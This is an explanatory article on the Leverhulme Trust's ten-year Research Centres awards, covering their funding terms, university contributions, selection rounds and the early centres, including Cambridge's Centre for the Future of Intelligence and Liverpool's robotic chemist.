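# The Leverhulme Research Centres scheme and its ten-year awards

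## The Leverhulme Trust and the terms of a ten-year award

A Leverhulme Research Centre is a centre at a UK university funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, with a grant of up to £10 million over as long as ten years. The grant is for opening a new field of research or reshaping an existing one. The Trust announced the scheme in December 2014 and has since made 13 awards in four competitive rounds (2015, 2018, 2021 and 2025). Applicants choose the topics, which have ranged from forensic science to demography to the future of artificial intelligence. A fifth round should open in February 2027.

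Both the sum and the length are far outside the Trust's usual range, since its standard project grant is capped at £500,000 and five years. A centre is therefore an unusually large risk for the Trust. How large depends on some less visible terms, including what the university has to contribute and how firm the commitment to the second five years is.

### Where the money comes from

The Leverhulme Trust originated in the will of William Lever, the soap manufacturer and first Viscount Leverhulme, who died in 1925. According to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024*, he left part of his shareholding in Lever Brothers in trust, with the income to go to certain trade charities and to scholarships for research and education. This later became a shareholding in Unilever. In 1983 the High Court approved a split in which a separate charity, with its own Unilever shares, took over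 the trade causes. The Trust has since dealt only with research and education.

At the end of 2024 the Trust had funds of £4,006 million, after deducting grants it had promised but not yet paid. Unilever shares still made up £2,134 million of its £4,332 million of investments, or 49%. The Trust calculates that a 1% fall in Unilever's share price reduces the value of its investments by £21.3 million, about the cost of two research centres.

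The trustees withdraw 3% a year of the investments' average value over the previous five years, so that one bad year on the stock market does not cut the grants budget sharply. They aim for a long-run return of 7%, which should leave enough after the withdrawal to keep up with inflation. The five-year average was £3,938 million at the end of 2024, and 3% of that is £118 million. The trustees have agreed to spend about £120 million a year over the next five years, before some extra money for the Trust's centenary. One centre at the full £10 million takes up a twelfth of a normal year's grants.

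The Trust works in responsive mode, meaning that applicants, not the funder, choose what to study. The main subject it excludes is medicine, because other funders already spend heavily on it. Gordon Marshall, then the Trust's director, described its other exclusions on a visit to the University of Kent. Fundermental's *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013* (2013), a blog post by one of the university's research funding staff, reports that he also ruled out policy-driven research, advocacy and work with an immediate commercial use. He warned that the Trust did not pay for "empire building". About 96% of awards were then in responsive mode, and the rest were Programme Grants of up to £1.75 million in areas that the trustees picked.

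### The launch in December 2014

Fourteen months later, Marshall launched a scheme with grants almost six times as large as the biggest Programme Grant. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015) dates the announcement to 10 December 2014. The Trust had set the themes for Programme Grants, but it let applicants choose the subjects of the new centres, extending responsive mode to large grants.

In its newsletter that January, the Leverhulme Trust (2015) said it aimed to fund "innovative research of the greatest originality". It wanted "bold, 'disruptive' thinking, capable of creating a step-change in the field", and results that would change how people understood "a topic of significance to contemporary societies". It expected centres to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in new combinations, and to be capable of becoming internationally recognised in their area. It also described the research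 it preferred as "perhaps somewhat higher risk".

Some of this puzzled applicants. *Picking Winners* describes a phone call to the Trust to ask what "disruptive thinking" meant. The staff were surprised by the question and said they meant "something out of the ordinary". The post also complains that a proposed centre had to be both realistic and unlike any other in the world. The complaint is fair, though the difficulty seems hard to avoid in any scheme meant to open new fields and spend its money competently.

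Marshall left open whether the scheme would be permanent. He wrote in the newsletter that he hoped it would prove "of sufficient appeal to the research community" for the Trust to run it regularly.

### The ceiling, the length and the director

The University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, a notice to Oxford academics, is the fullest public statement of the terms. Details may have changed since, but the later calls include the same main terms.

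The grant in that round was up to £1 million a year for between five and ten years. Universities have described the length differently. For the 2021 round, Bournemouth University (2020) told its staff that awards would last five to ten years, while University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres* gave the terms as £1 million a year for ten years. By the 2024 call, Bournemouth University advertised £10 million for up to ten years. The difference matters to applicants because a five-year centre at £1 million a year would receive only £5 million. It seems to have mattered less in practice, at least in 2021, when the Trust recorded exactly £30 million for three centres, so each presumably received the maximum.

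Every centre has a named director. *Restricted Call*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, describes the director's job as providing intellectual and organisational leadership and ensuring that the research agenda is carried out. A centre may be based at one university or work as a hub with partner universities as "spokes", though each university may lead only one bid.

The medical exclusion in the 2018 terms covered studies of disease, illness and disability in humans and animals, and research meant to inform clinical practice or lead to medical applications. A centre also could not duplicate an existing one of comparable size. The Trust encouraged centres to raise other money alongside its own, but would not normally award a follow-on grant. The grant holder or the university was responsible for arranging any continuation of the centre after the award ended.

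### What the £10 million buys

Under the 2018 terms, at least 75% of the budget had to be spent on research staff, which included research assistants, postgraduate students and the cost of replacing academics' teaching. Up to 25% could be spent on associated costs such as technical and computing support, travel and consumables.

A centre with the maximum award therefore has at least £750,000 a year to spend on people. If a postdoctoral researcher costs roughly £60,000 a year in salary and employer's contributions, that pays for about twelve postdocs, or for fewer postdocs and a group of doctoral students. This is enough to support a medium-sized research group for ten years. The Trust does not pay for buildings or other infrastructure, so the host has to provide the offices.

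The Trust also pays no overheads, as it tells applicants to another of its schemes (Leverhulme Trust, 2025). UK universities calculate a project's full economic cost by adding to its direct costs a share of the cost of their buildings, libraries and administration, and of the time of the permanent academics involved. The government's research councils normally pay 80% of this total, but the Trust does not fund on this basis.

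The Oxford notice says the Trust is "not permitted" to fund overheads but does not explain why. The restriction probably comes from the Trust's charitable objective, which is to provide scholarships and similar support for research and education. It also fits a common arrangement in British research, in which charities pay for the research and the state helps to pay for the universities that house it. The state contributes through what the Trust calls the Research Charities Support Fund, "a contribution towards university overhead costs". Universities receive this money as part of their general government funding, roughly in proportion to the research income they win from charities. The Trust does not say how much the fund adds to its grants. Because the money goes to the university centrally, the department that hosts a centre may see little of it.

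### What the university adds

The host university covers the remaining gap, mostly in kind, by providing staff time, space and services instead of cash. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) discusses this cost unusually openly. Glasgow wrote it before the Trust had published guidance for the 2027 round, so it is based on previous calls.

The largest item is academics' time. According to Glasgow, a centre can claim teaching replacement only for people in leadership roles, at up to a third of a full-time post over three years. Other academics on the bid give their time in kind. A director who spent a third of the working week on the centre for all ten years would contribute about 3.3 years of full-time work, and the grant would cover one of them. The university would pay for the other 2.3, and for a smaller shortfall for each theme leader.

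Successful centres have usually come with further support. Glasgow suggests one university-funded studentship for every £1 million of grant as a guide, or ten for a full award. It also mentions fee waivers for some international students, cheap or free use of facilities, and administrators' time. Schools and colleges that join a Glasgow-led bid must accept a "negative contribution" of at least 10%, meaning that the project costs them more than it brings in. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* warns those planning to join bids led elsewhere that partner universities should expect much the same.

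Some hosts also put in cash. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford started in 2019 with £14.3 million for ten years from the Trust and Nuffield College. The Trust's share cannot have been above £10 million, so at least £4.3 million probably came from Nuffield, and few universities have a college that wealthy.

The Trust knows that universities are short of money. *Research funding requires research capacity*, a Wonkhe article setting out the Trust's centenary plans, justifies extra spending partly by pointing to universities' rising costs and uncertain income from international students. Universities had been paying half the salary for the Trust's Early Career Fellowships, and the Trust has promised to reduce that share. Its 2024 report contains no similar promise for centres. This looks like a weakness in the scheme's design, because a university that wins a centre commits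 itself to ten years of costs that it cannot easily cut if its finances get worse.

### Against the standard project grant

The Trust's main line of funding is the Research Project Grant, which is also open to any eligible topic. The Trust's guidance for 2025 sets the maximum at £500,000 for up to five years, with no money for the applicant's salary. A centre can receive twenty times as much in total and ten times as much per year (£1 million compared with £100,000).

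The Trust funds centres and project grants from the same withdrawal from its investments. In 2024 it awarded £49.6 million in project grants, 41% of the year's total, and received 1,018 applications for them. A round of three centres costs as much as 60 project grants at the maximum. The centres could be worth the money, but only if they are more valuable than 60 separate projects, each on a topic that a different applicant thought worth several years of work.

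### How the Trust commits the money

The Leverhulme Trust's accounting is some evidence that it does not expect to withdraw from a ten-year award early. The Trust records the full amount of a grant as a liability once the trustees have approved it, the recipient knows, and no conditions within the Trust's control remain. It does this even for multi-year grants, and it does not discount later payments to present value.

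This makes centre awards appear as spikes in the accounts. The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2021* lists that year's round at £30 million, or 22% of the £137.5 million of grants awarded, although most of the cash would be paid out years later. Total awards had been £91.8 million the year before. The scheme appears at zero in 2023 and 2024, when the Trust was still paying for existing centres. A reader of a single year's report could conclude either that centres dominate the Trust's spending or that the Trust had abandoned them.

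At the end of 2024 the Trust owed £329 million in grants across all its schemes, more than two and a half times what it had awarded that year. Only £130 million of this was due after more than twelve months.

The only checkpoint is a five-year review, which every centre faces. The trustees state in their accounts that they do not regard it as a performance-related condition. This is partly an accounting matter, because the Trust could not record the full £10 million at the start if payment of the second half depended on passing the review. But it also suggests that the trustees expect to pay in full, and that a centre would have to go badly wrong to lose its money.

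It is much less clear what the review examines. The 2018 terms provided only for "an appropriate mid-grant review" and gave no criteria. Under the Trust's general rules, holders of multi-year grants report annually and at the end, and the Trust grades the final reports against the aims of the original bid, paying particular attention to findings and publications. A review of a centre probably considers similar things, but this is a guess.

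The accounts also do not show whether a centre has ever lost money at its review. They contain a line for changes to grants from earlier years, which came to a net reduction of £9.0 million in 2024 and £7.0 million in 2023. That line combines top-ups, unspent balances on finished grants and awards that nobody took up, and it is not split by scheme, so it could include a cut to one centre without showing it. At least one centre from the first round appears to have been funded for the full ten years. A University of Dundee spokesman told The Courier that the ten-year grant for its forensic science centre ran until July 2026.

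### What inflation takes

The £10 million is a cash figure. Take a centre that receives £1 million at the start of each year for ten years, with no adjustment for prices, and assume inflation of 3%. The first payment is worth £1 million. The second is worth £1 million divided by 1.03, the third £1 million divided by 1.03 squared, and so on up to the tenth, which buys what £766,000 would have bought at the start. The ten payments add up to about £8.8 million in first-year money. At 2% inflation the total is £9.2 million, and at 5% it is £8.1 million. (Actual inflation has been much less smooth than this. In the UK it went above 11% in October 2022, when the first centres were past the middle of their awards.)

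The Trust may make up some of the difference. Its general advice on budgets, published in its May newsletter (Leverhulme Trust, 2015), is to include inflation in non-salary costs from the start but leave future pay awards out of the salary budget. The Trust will then "endeavour to cover inflationary increases subject to any maximum grant value". The advice does not mention centres. If it applies to them, it protects only those that bid for less than the £10 million maximum, and the three centres of 2021 appear to have bid for the full amount. Pay rises would cause most of the shortfall, because at least three quarters of a centre's budget goes on people.

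The Trust can make exceptions. During the pandemic it set aside up to £10 million to help grant holders with extra costs, and had committed £5.3 million of this by the end of 2021. But this was emergency help that a director could not have counted on when planning.

Research Professional News reported that the 2024 call also kept the 2014 maximum of £10 million over ten years. UK consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between the two calls, so a new centre awarded the maximum starts with nearly a quarter less buying power than the first ones had.

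### Whether longer and larger grants work better

The Trust defends long awards by arguing that fundamental research is slow and its value often appears decades later. Its current director, Anna Vignoles, made this point about blue-sky research when the Trust announced its centenary funding (*£100 million investment ‘shows confidence’ in blue-sky research*, Times Higher Education, 2025). The argument is plausible, but it does not show that one ten-year grant is better than two five-year grants, or that a researcher with a secure decade will take more risks.

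The best-known evidence on that comes from American biomedicine. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, appoints researchers for renewable five-year terms, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Standard grants from the US government's National Institutes of Health are usually shorter, tied to a specific project, and harder to renew after a failure. The economists compared about 70 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with about 400 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on government grants. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the appointees and looked at how each scientist's output changed over time.

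The appointees published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. The flops are arguably the most interesting result because they suggest that the appointees had started taking bigger risks. If the institute had simply picked people who were about to do well, one would expect more hits but not more flops.

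The study has serious limits as a defence of Leverhulme centres. The institute did not choose its scientists at random, and weighting can correct only for recorded differences. Its appointments also brought more money, prestige and useful feedback along with the longer horizon, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from length alone. The terms were five years, not ten, and the subjects were individual biomedical scientists who were already stars. A Leverhulme centre is a team from several disciplines, working outside medicine, often on a topic with no established field behind it. The finding about tolerance of early failure probably carries over best. It makes the five-year review important, because a director who fears the review will plan for safe results by year four, whatever the length of the grant.

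The evidence on grant size supports the scheme less. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie (2013) asked whether a funder gets more from a few large grants or many small ones. They related the funding of university researchers in three disciplines, all with grants from Canada's natural sciences and engineering council, to their publications and citations over four years. Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact, and impact per dollar fell as grants grew. Researchers whose funding increased did not reliably produce more afterwards.

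Fortin and Currie's result is evidence for splitting the Trust's £30 million into 60 project grants, but not enough to justify doing so. They studied grants to individuals, all far smaller than £1 million a year, and four years of citations would miss most of what a new field might eventually produce. Some work also needs a group of people from different disciplines in one place, which 60 separate grants would not provide. But the result does put the burden of proof on those who favour the large award. If a centre mainly produces more of the papers its members would have written anyway, the Trust would probably have done better with the small grants.

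## How bids are selected

Applicants must show the Trust that a centre would add substantially to what smaller projects in the same area could achieve. They must also promise to create or reshape a field, bring several disciplines together, and avoid duplicating any existing centre of similar size. Each university may lead only one bid, so most teams have to make this case twice, first to their own university and then to the Trust.

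### What applicants have to show

The selection criteria have hardly changed since the 2018 round. In the 2024 call, which Bournemouth University reproduced for its staff, the Trust asked for a topic large enough to support "an ambitious but realistic research agenda" for up to ten years. It ruled out proposals that would duplicate centres funded by the research councils or universities' own centres. Before the 2018 round, Gordon Marshall told Research Professional News that the boldest and bravest ideas would win.

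Added value is probably the easiest test for a good research group to fail. A group with a strong record can fill ten years with worthwhile projects, but a series of ordinary grants could also fund them. The group needs to propose something that only a centre makes possible, such as training a generation of doctoral students in a mix of subjects that no department teaches.

The Trust also has general criteria for all its schemes, which the Leverhulme Trust sets out in its annual reports:

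- Originality means going beyond the incremental development of a single discipline.
- Importance means that the work will enable further research.
- Significance means that the work matters outside one field and can excite people in others.
- Merit covers the research design and the suitability of the researchers and their institution.

The Trust particularly welcomes applications that reflect personal vision or curiosity, take appropriate risks, depart from established ways of working, or cross disciplines. It gives no weights for these qualities, so applicants have to guess how much extra risk it will accept in return for more originality.

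The Trust excludes more than medicine. The fullest list is in a 2022 notice from Cambridge's physics department about another of the Trust's schemes, the Research Leadership Awards. It includes the exclusions that Marshall had described at Kent (policy-driven research, advocacy and work with an immediate commercial aim), as well as areas that the research councils or other major public funders currently treat as priorities, and projects that mostly assemble a database and do little research with it. These exclusions probably apply to centres too, because C2D3 refers centre applicants to the Trust's general list. But the Trust can't be applying the rule on public priorities very strictly, since it has funded centres on climate change and artificial intelligence.

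### One bid per university

The Trust has limited each lead institution to one bid since the launch. It uses the same limit for Research Leadership Awards (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). The limit was a change from 2013, when, according to Fundermental, Marshall said at Kent that the Trust did not "manage demand" as the research councils did, and that it funded applicants whose quality was acceptable.

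The limit probably reflects the Trust's capacity to handle bids. In 2013 the Trust had 14 staff for about 4,000 applications a year, while the Economic and Social Research Council had 125 staff for about 800. By 2024 the Trust had grown to only 19 staff, with nearly as many applications as in 2013. It also relies on the good will of academics to review bids, and lists this reliance among its main risks.

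The limit covers only the lead role, though Glasgow has warned its staff that the Trust might restrict partnerships as well in 2027.

In practice, universities control which teams can apply. In the 2021 round, Bournemouth University had to choose its team and send the Trust the lead applicant's name, department and email address before the Trust would give that person access to its online application system. A team that lost the internal selection could not apply as a lead.

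The research officer behind Fundermental described running Kent's internal selection for the 2015 round. Academics had a month and a half to write a three-page expression of interest. During that time, the officer spoke to at least three groups of prospective applicants, helped one of them look for partners, and answered questions such as whether a film-maker counted as a staff cost. Ten teams applied. A panel from across the faculties struggled to choose, partly because the bids were good and partly because they had so little in common, and nine teams were rejected.

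The University of Kent asked for more in the next round. Its *Leverhulme Research Centres: Internal Call for Expressions of Interest* (2017) required up to 1,000 words on the proposed centre, a page of approximate costs and a CV of up to two pages for each investigator. Teams had to submit these four days after the Trust's own call opened. Kent told applicants that the panel, led by the deputy vice-chancellor for research, would consider the involvement of the social sciences and humanities because the Trust was keen on it in that round. An internal panel therefore selects bids partly by predicting what the Trust will like.

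### From the call to the award

Newcastle University was already looking for possible teams for the 2025 round in December 2023, before there was a call. The Trust opened the round on 21 February 2024, as Research Professional News reported, and set a deadline of 7 June for outline applications.

That left just over 15 weeks, much of which went on internal selection. Bournemouth University gave its teams until 20 March to submit expressions of interest and planned to choose one by 5 April. The chosen team then had nine weeks to develop its bid, and the university's financial sign-off was due on 21 May. The Trust decided on the awards in March 2025, nine months after the outline deadline, and announced them on 9 April.

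| Round | Call opened | Outlines due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 December 2014 | Unclear | Four awards at the end of 2015 |
| 2018 | 4 September 2017 | 9 January 2018 | Three awards, public by 11 January 2019 |
| 2021 | January 2021 | 16 April 2021 | Three awards in November 2021 |
| 2025 | 21 February 2024 | 7 June 2024 | Three awards, announced on 9 April 2025 |
| 2027 | February 2027 (planned) | June 2027 (planned) | Probably the first half of 2028 |

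The wait between outline and result was about seven months in the 2021 round. In the 2018 round, a year passed before the University of York's *£10m Centre for Anthropocene Biodiversity announced* (2019) reported the result. The estimate for 2027 assumes a wait in this range.

Much less is public about what happens during the wait. The outline is short, and in the 2021 round it included a five-page description of the centre, which the University of Oxford also used to choose between its own teams. The word "outline" implies that the Trust then asks a shortlist for full applications, and there would be time for this, but the call notices that universities circulated give dates only for the outline. They do not mention interviews, so it is unclear whether the Trust holds any. The 2015 round may have worked differently, since neither the Leverhulme Trust's *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015)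 nor the Kent account mentions an outline stage.

The Leverhulme Trust says that all applications go through peer review and that it considers the reviewers' comments in every decision. It does not say whether reviewers see the outline bid for a centre, the full application or both.

The Trust Board makes the final decision. Before the centres scheme existed, Marshall said at Kent that the trustees relied on the reviews and on a small group of academic advisers. Few trustees seem to be academics. Of the thirteen people who served on the board at some point in 2024, the annual report gives only Keith Gull the title of professor. This probably makes the significance criterion more important than it looks, because a bid that excites only specialists still needs approval from a board that seems to include few of them.

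### A team's chances

The Leverhulme Trust does not appear to have published the number of bids for any round. Across all its schemes, it received 3,640 applications in 2021 and made 664 grants, or 18%. It has put success rates at roughly 17% to 41%, depending on the scheme. These figures are a poor guide to the chances of a centre bid, which are almost certainly lower.

A simple formula gives a sense of how much lower. Assume that every team has equal odds at each stage, and count a team among its own internal rivals. Its chance of winning a centre is then:

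(1 ÷ internal rivals) × (awards ÷ bids received)

Kent had ten teams in the 2015 round and picked one, and the Trust made four awards. If the Trust received 60 bids, a hypothetical figure, each Kent team initially had a 1 in 150 chance of an award (1/10 × 4/60). Once Kent had picked its team, that team's chance was 1 in 15.

The one-bid rule also limits how low a team's chance of winning can fall. The UK has roughly 150 universities. If every one of them had bid in 2015, a Kent team would still have had a 1 in 375 chance before internal selection. In a round with three awards, a team that has won its internal selection has at least a 2% chance on these assumptions.

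Limiting each university to one bid need not change a team's average chance of winning. Suppose 60 universities have ten teams each, and the Trust makes four awards. A team's chance is 1 in 150 whether all 600 teams apply to the Trust or each university first chooses one. The rule means that universities turn down 540 teams, when most have written only a few pages. If those teams applied to the Trust instead, it would receive around 14% more applications in a typical year, and all the extra ones would be for very large grants.

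The rule does shift the odds between universities. With the same 60 bids, a team at a university with 20 contenders has a 1 in 300 chance, while a team at a university with two has a 1 in 30 chance. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because a bid that has beaten 19 others should be stronger than average, and Cambridge, Imperial and Oxford led six of the first ten centres. Past winners may also have an advantage in knowing how to apply. Before the 2021 round, Oxford arranged for Melinda Mills, the director of its existing centre, to tell prospective applicants how she had prepared her bid. But a large university with two outstanding ideas still has to drop one, however weak the bids from elsewhere.

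### Internal selection for the 2027 round

The Universities of Glasgow and Bath started their internal contests for 2027 well before the Trust issued its call. Glasgow could do so because the Trust had confirmed that it did not intend to restrict the disciplines.

Glasgow's process has three compulsory stages. Applicants first had to talk to their college's research office, then submit a short, unscored expression of interest by 8 October 2026. Glasgow also planned an optional two-hour online session for late October, where teams could pitch their ideas and get feedback with no effect on the selection. The third stage, a full internal application, was due on 3 December. A panel with members from each college will choose the winner in the week of 25 January 2027, and applicants should hear by 5 February.

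The University of Glasgow's *Internal Application Form for Leverhulme Research Centres* is at most three pages long. Teams must identify other centres or well-funded initiatives in the area, explain why their own centre would not duplicate them, and describe how they would sustain the research for ten years. They also need a statement of support confirming that their schools and colleges will provide the in-kind contributions. Glasgow forbids applicants from having generative AI write any section without human involvement, and reviewers from putting applications into AI tools.

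The University of Bath shortlists teams earlier and spends more on the finalists. According to its *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026), teams could develop ideas from May and had to submit short expressions of interest around mid-September. A panel would then choose up to three teams to write longer versions, with money available for travel, workshops and research assistants' time. A university-wide panel, including the pro-vice-chancellor for research, is due to choose between them in December 2026.

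Bath's winner should have about six months before the June deadline and Glasgow's about four, compared with Bournemouth's nine weeks in 2024. But Bath and Glasgow are choosing before the Trust has published its guidance, so a late change in the terms could leave them with the wrong bid.

### Objections to the process

The research officer at Kent resented having to do the funder's work. The complaint is reasonable, since the Trust saves the cost of sifting bids and the universities get nothing for doing it. But somebody has to reject most of the teams, and doing so takes less work after three pages than after a full application. Academics also waste less time on hopeless bids, unless the short form attracts many teams that would not otherwise have applied.

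The officer also thought the contest helped the losers, because it had produced ten collaborations that might lead to good work. *Picking Winners* concedes that these might have formed anyway, and it does not record whether any of the nine rejected ones survived, so this is weak evidence for the scheme. The argument is stronger where universities plan for unsuccessful teams. Bath promises to help them find other routes for their ideas, and Glasgow has timed its decision so that they can still join bids led elsewhere.

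Vague terms make it harder for universities to rank proposals. The Trust's staff explained "disruptive thinking" over the phone in terms that are clear enough in ordinary English but give little help in ranking ten proposals. The word "disruptive" does not appear in the later call texts that Oxford and Bournemouth circulated. The Trust kept its requirement that the work establish or reshape a field, which a panel can at least debate.

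Comparing unlike proposals is a more serious problem. The Trust Board has to do this too, but it has advice from peer reviewers. A university panel usually consists of senior research managers and faculty representatives, who may know little about most of the topics and may well judge bids on things that are easier to compare. Glasgow, for instance, asks on its form for the proposed director's previous major grants, fellowships and membership of bodies such as the Royal Society. Marshall had said at Kent that the Trust was not interested in indicators of prestige, only in the project's potential and the applicant's ability to do it. Glasgow might reply that a record of large grants is some evidence of the ability to run a centre for ten years.

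Universities can also add their own requirements. Bath requires contributions from disciplines in at least three of its four faculties and schools, so it might reject a proposal to combine physics and chemistry in a radically new way, even if the proposal would satisfy the Trust.

All this makes it harder for a bid to be both bold and realistic. An idea that half of all panels would love and half would dismiss needs a favourable panel twice, first at the university and then at the Trust. A solid proposal that nobody objects to is more likely to pass the university stage, even if the Trust would have preferred the risky one.

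## The first four centres, funded in 2015

The four universities that won centres in 2015 each reported an award of the full £10 million, so the round cost about £40 million. This was more than a third of the £110 million that the Trust gave out that year (Leverhulme Trust, 2016).

| Centre | First director | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Huw Price | Develop a new interdisciplinary field on the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence |
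| Forensic Science, Dundee | Sue Black | "Disrupt the current inertia" in forensic science |
| Functional Materials Design, Liverpool | Andrew Cooper | Transform the design of materials at the atomic scale by combining chemistry with computer science |
| Climate Change Mitigation, Sheffield | David Beerling | Address global climate change |

Some of these aims are much easier to check than others. Liverpool could fail to change how chemists design materials, but almost any useful result from Sheffield would count as addressing climate change. The bids were presumably more specific.

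### How the Cambridge centre began

The Cambridge bid grew out of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's future such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Price, a philosopher, developed it with CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The university's humanities research centre, CRASSH, also helped. According to the University of Cambridge (2015), Price said a proposal spanning four universities and many disciplines would have been impossible without CRASSH.

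The new centre was to be independent of CSER and have a wider remit. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that CSER focused on catastrophic risk and superintelligence, while the new centre would also study nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, and the opportunities AI might bring. The wider remit probably helped the bid, since the Trust wanted centres to draw on several disciplines and a second centre like CSER would have been hard to justify.

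A well-known researcher led each partner university's part: Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes as the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. Russell and Shanahan were AI researchers. Few academics worked on AI's long-term effects in 2015, and no university had many of them, which is probably why the bid took the form of a network.

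Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the partners, but the length of the funding seems to have mattered to him at least as much. Elon Musk had put $10 million into research grants on AI safety that January, but a researcher could not plan a career around one round of grants. Ten years of funding would help make the subject one in which "the best talents can be expected to have lasting careers".

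### Changes in its projects and leadership

Stephen Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016. It began with seven projects in a three-year first phase, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. One project was on the value alignment problem, or how to stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values. Another was on how governments might regulate autonomous weapons. Others dealt with the nature of intelligence, whether an AI could be an agent or a person, and how to make algorithms transparent.

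The list of projects later grew to ten. Price writes in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that each project had an academic leader, most employed at least one postdoc, and most involved more than one institution. The projects were also a way to recruit people from other fields into the centre's community.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has since replaced the projects with five broader programmes: kinds of intelligence; futures and responsibility; narratives and justice; trust and society; and innovation and praxis. Value alignment no longer has its own heading. The closest match is the futures programme, which the centre runs jointly with CSER, so CSER again shares the work nearest to the original worry about advanced AI. Much of the rest concerns AI's effects on society now, including discrimination, democracy and the natural environment. This fits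 the broad remit of 2015, although the Trust's one-line summary mentioned only long-term impacts.

Stephen Cave, a philosopher and writer, joined as executive director in July 2016 and is now academic director, the post Price held at the launch. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, has taken over as executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. The centre now lists only Imperial and Berkeley as partners. It no longer lists Oxford, probably because the university's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024.

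The centre has also lost staff to AI companies. Henry Shevlin, an associate director who came to Cambridge in 2017, took a job as a philosopher at Google DeepMind starting in May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. His subjects there include machine consciousness and relationships between people and AI. His move is evidence that people can now make careers in the field, as Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped, though some of the best jobs are outside universities.

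### Animal tests, teaching and government advice

The work on kinds of intelligence produced the Animal-AI tests, which adapt experiments on animal cognition for AI systems. Matthew Crosby and colleagues built a virtual arena in which an agent has to find food. In one kind of test, the food rolls behind a wall, and the agent passes only if it goes round to look. An agent that has learned only to head for visible food fails. The researchers ran a competition in 2019 and kept the tests secret so entrants couldn't train their agents on them.

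Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, then compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the AI agents on some of the tests. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children were clearly better at taking detours and at finding food that had gone out of sight. These were small agents trained for one competition, so their scores don't show what AI can do now. Cambridge researchers were still using the arena in 2024, to test general-purpose language models.

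The centre added teaching later. Its part-time master's course in AI ethics was the first of its kind in the UK and was entering its fourth year in late 2023. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Dorian Peters, then an associate director, describes its students as senior people from most of the large technology companies, along with lawyers, journalists, artists, and staff from city councils and the National Health Service. A second, research-based master's course on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms had just begun. Courses matter for a centre with a fixed-term grant because they bring in fees and give the university a reason to create permanent posts.

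Cambridge makes its strongest claims about policy. Its *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* credits the centre's research with getting AI governance into the remit of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body set up by the UK government. It quotes a civil servant, Cora Govett, who says Cave helped her team establish the need for such a body and "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. Her account is good evidence of influence on the new body, but it falls slightly short of supporting the university's claim about the remit. Members of the centre also led one of four tracks at a United Nations summit on AI, focusing on trust in the technology.

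The same Cambridge account refers to the centre's "research and lobbying activities". This is odd, because the Trust excludes advocacy and policy-driven research. The most likely explanation is that the Trust objects to research designed around a policy goal, not to academics advising governments on their findings. But the two are hard to separate in a field like AI governance.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

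In November 2023 Cambridge grouped the centre with CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems, in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity within the School of Arts and Humanities. Cambridge hoped that people who build AI would work more closely with those who study its consequences. The three centres kept their names and their own leaders. Cave became the institute's director and is now co-director.

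The institute also gives the centre a place in the university that does not depend on the Leverhulme grant. The Institute for Technology and Humanity has announced two assistant professorships at the centre, Peters's in ethical design and Lucius Caviola's in the social science of AI. The centre also has an assistant professor of law and AI, Christoph Winter, and an associate professor, Claire Benn, who directs one of the master's courses. Posts like these normally outlast a research grant. Another member, Beryl Pong, holds a fellowship from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder.

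Cambridge built much of what it promised, namely a community of researchers from many disciplines, with its own students and teaching posts. It's much harder to say how far the centre created the field, because interest in AI's effects grew enormously after 2015 for reasons unrelated to the Trust, mainly the rapid improvement of AI itself. The centre's best claim to credit is that it was already working on the subject when governments started asking for advice.

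### Liverpool's robot chemist

Liverpool's best-known result is a robot that runs chemistry experiments by itself. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Benjamin Burger, Cooper and colleagues used it to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot drove around an ordinary laboratory and used its arm to prepare samples and operate the instruments.

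The search had ten variables, far too many to test every combination. After each batch of experiments, an algorithm estimated how untested recipes would perform and chose the next batch, balancing promising recipes against ones whose performance was uncertain. The robot did 688 experiments in eight days, and its best mixture was six times as active as the one it started with. Cooper (2025), in *How the UK can lead the materials sector with AI and robotics*, called this a "PhD in a week". The comparison is fair for the number of experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the ingredients, and a PhD also involves working out why something happens.

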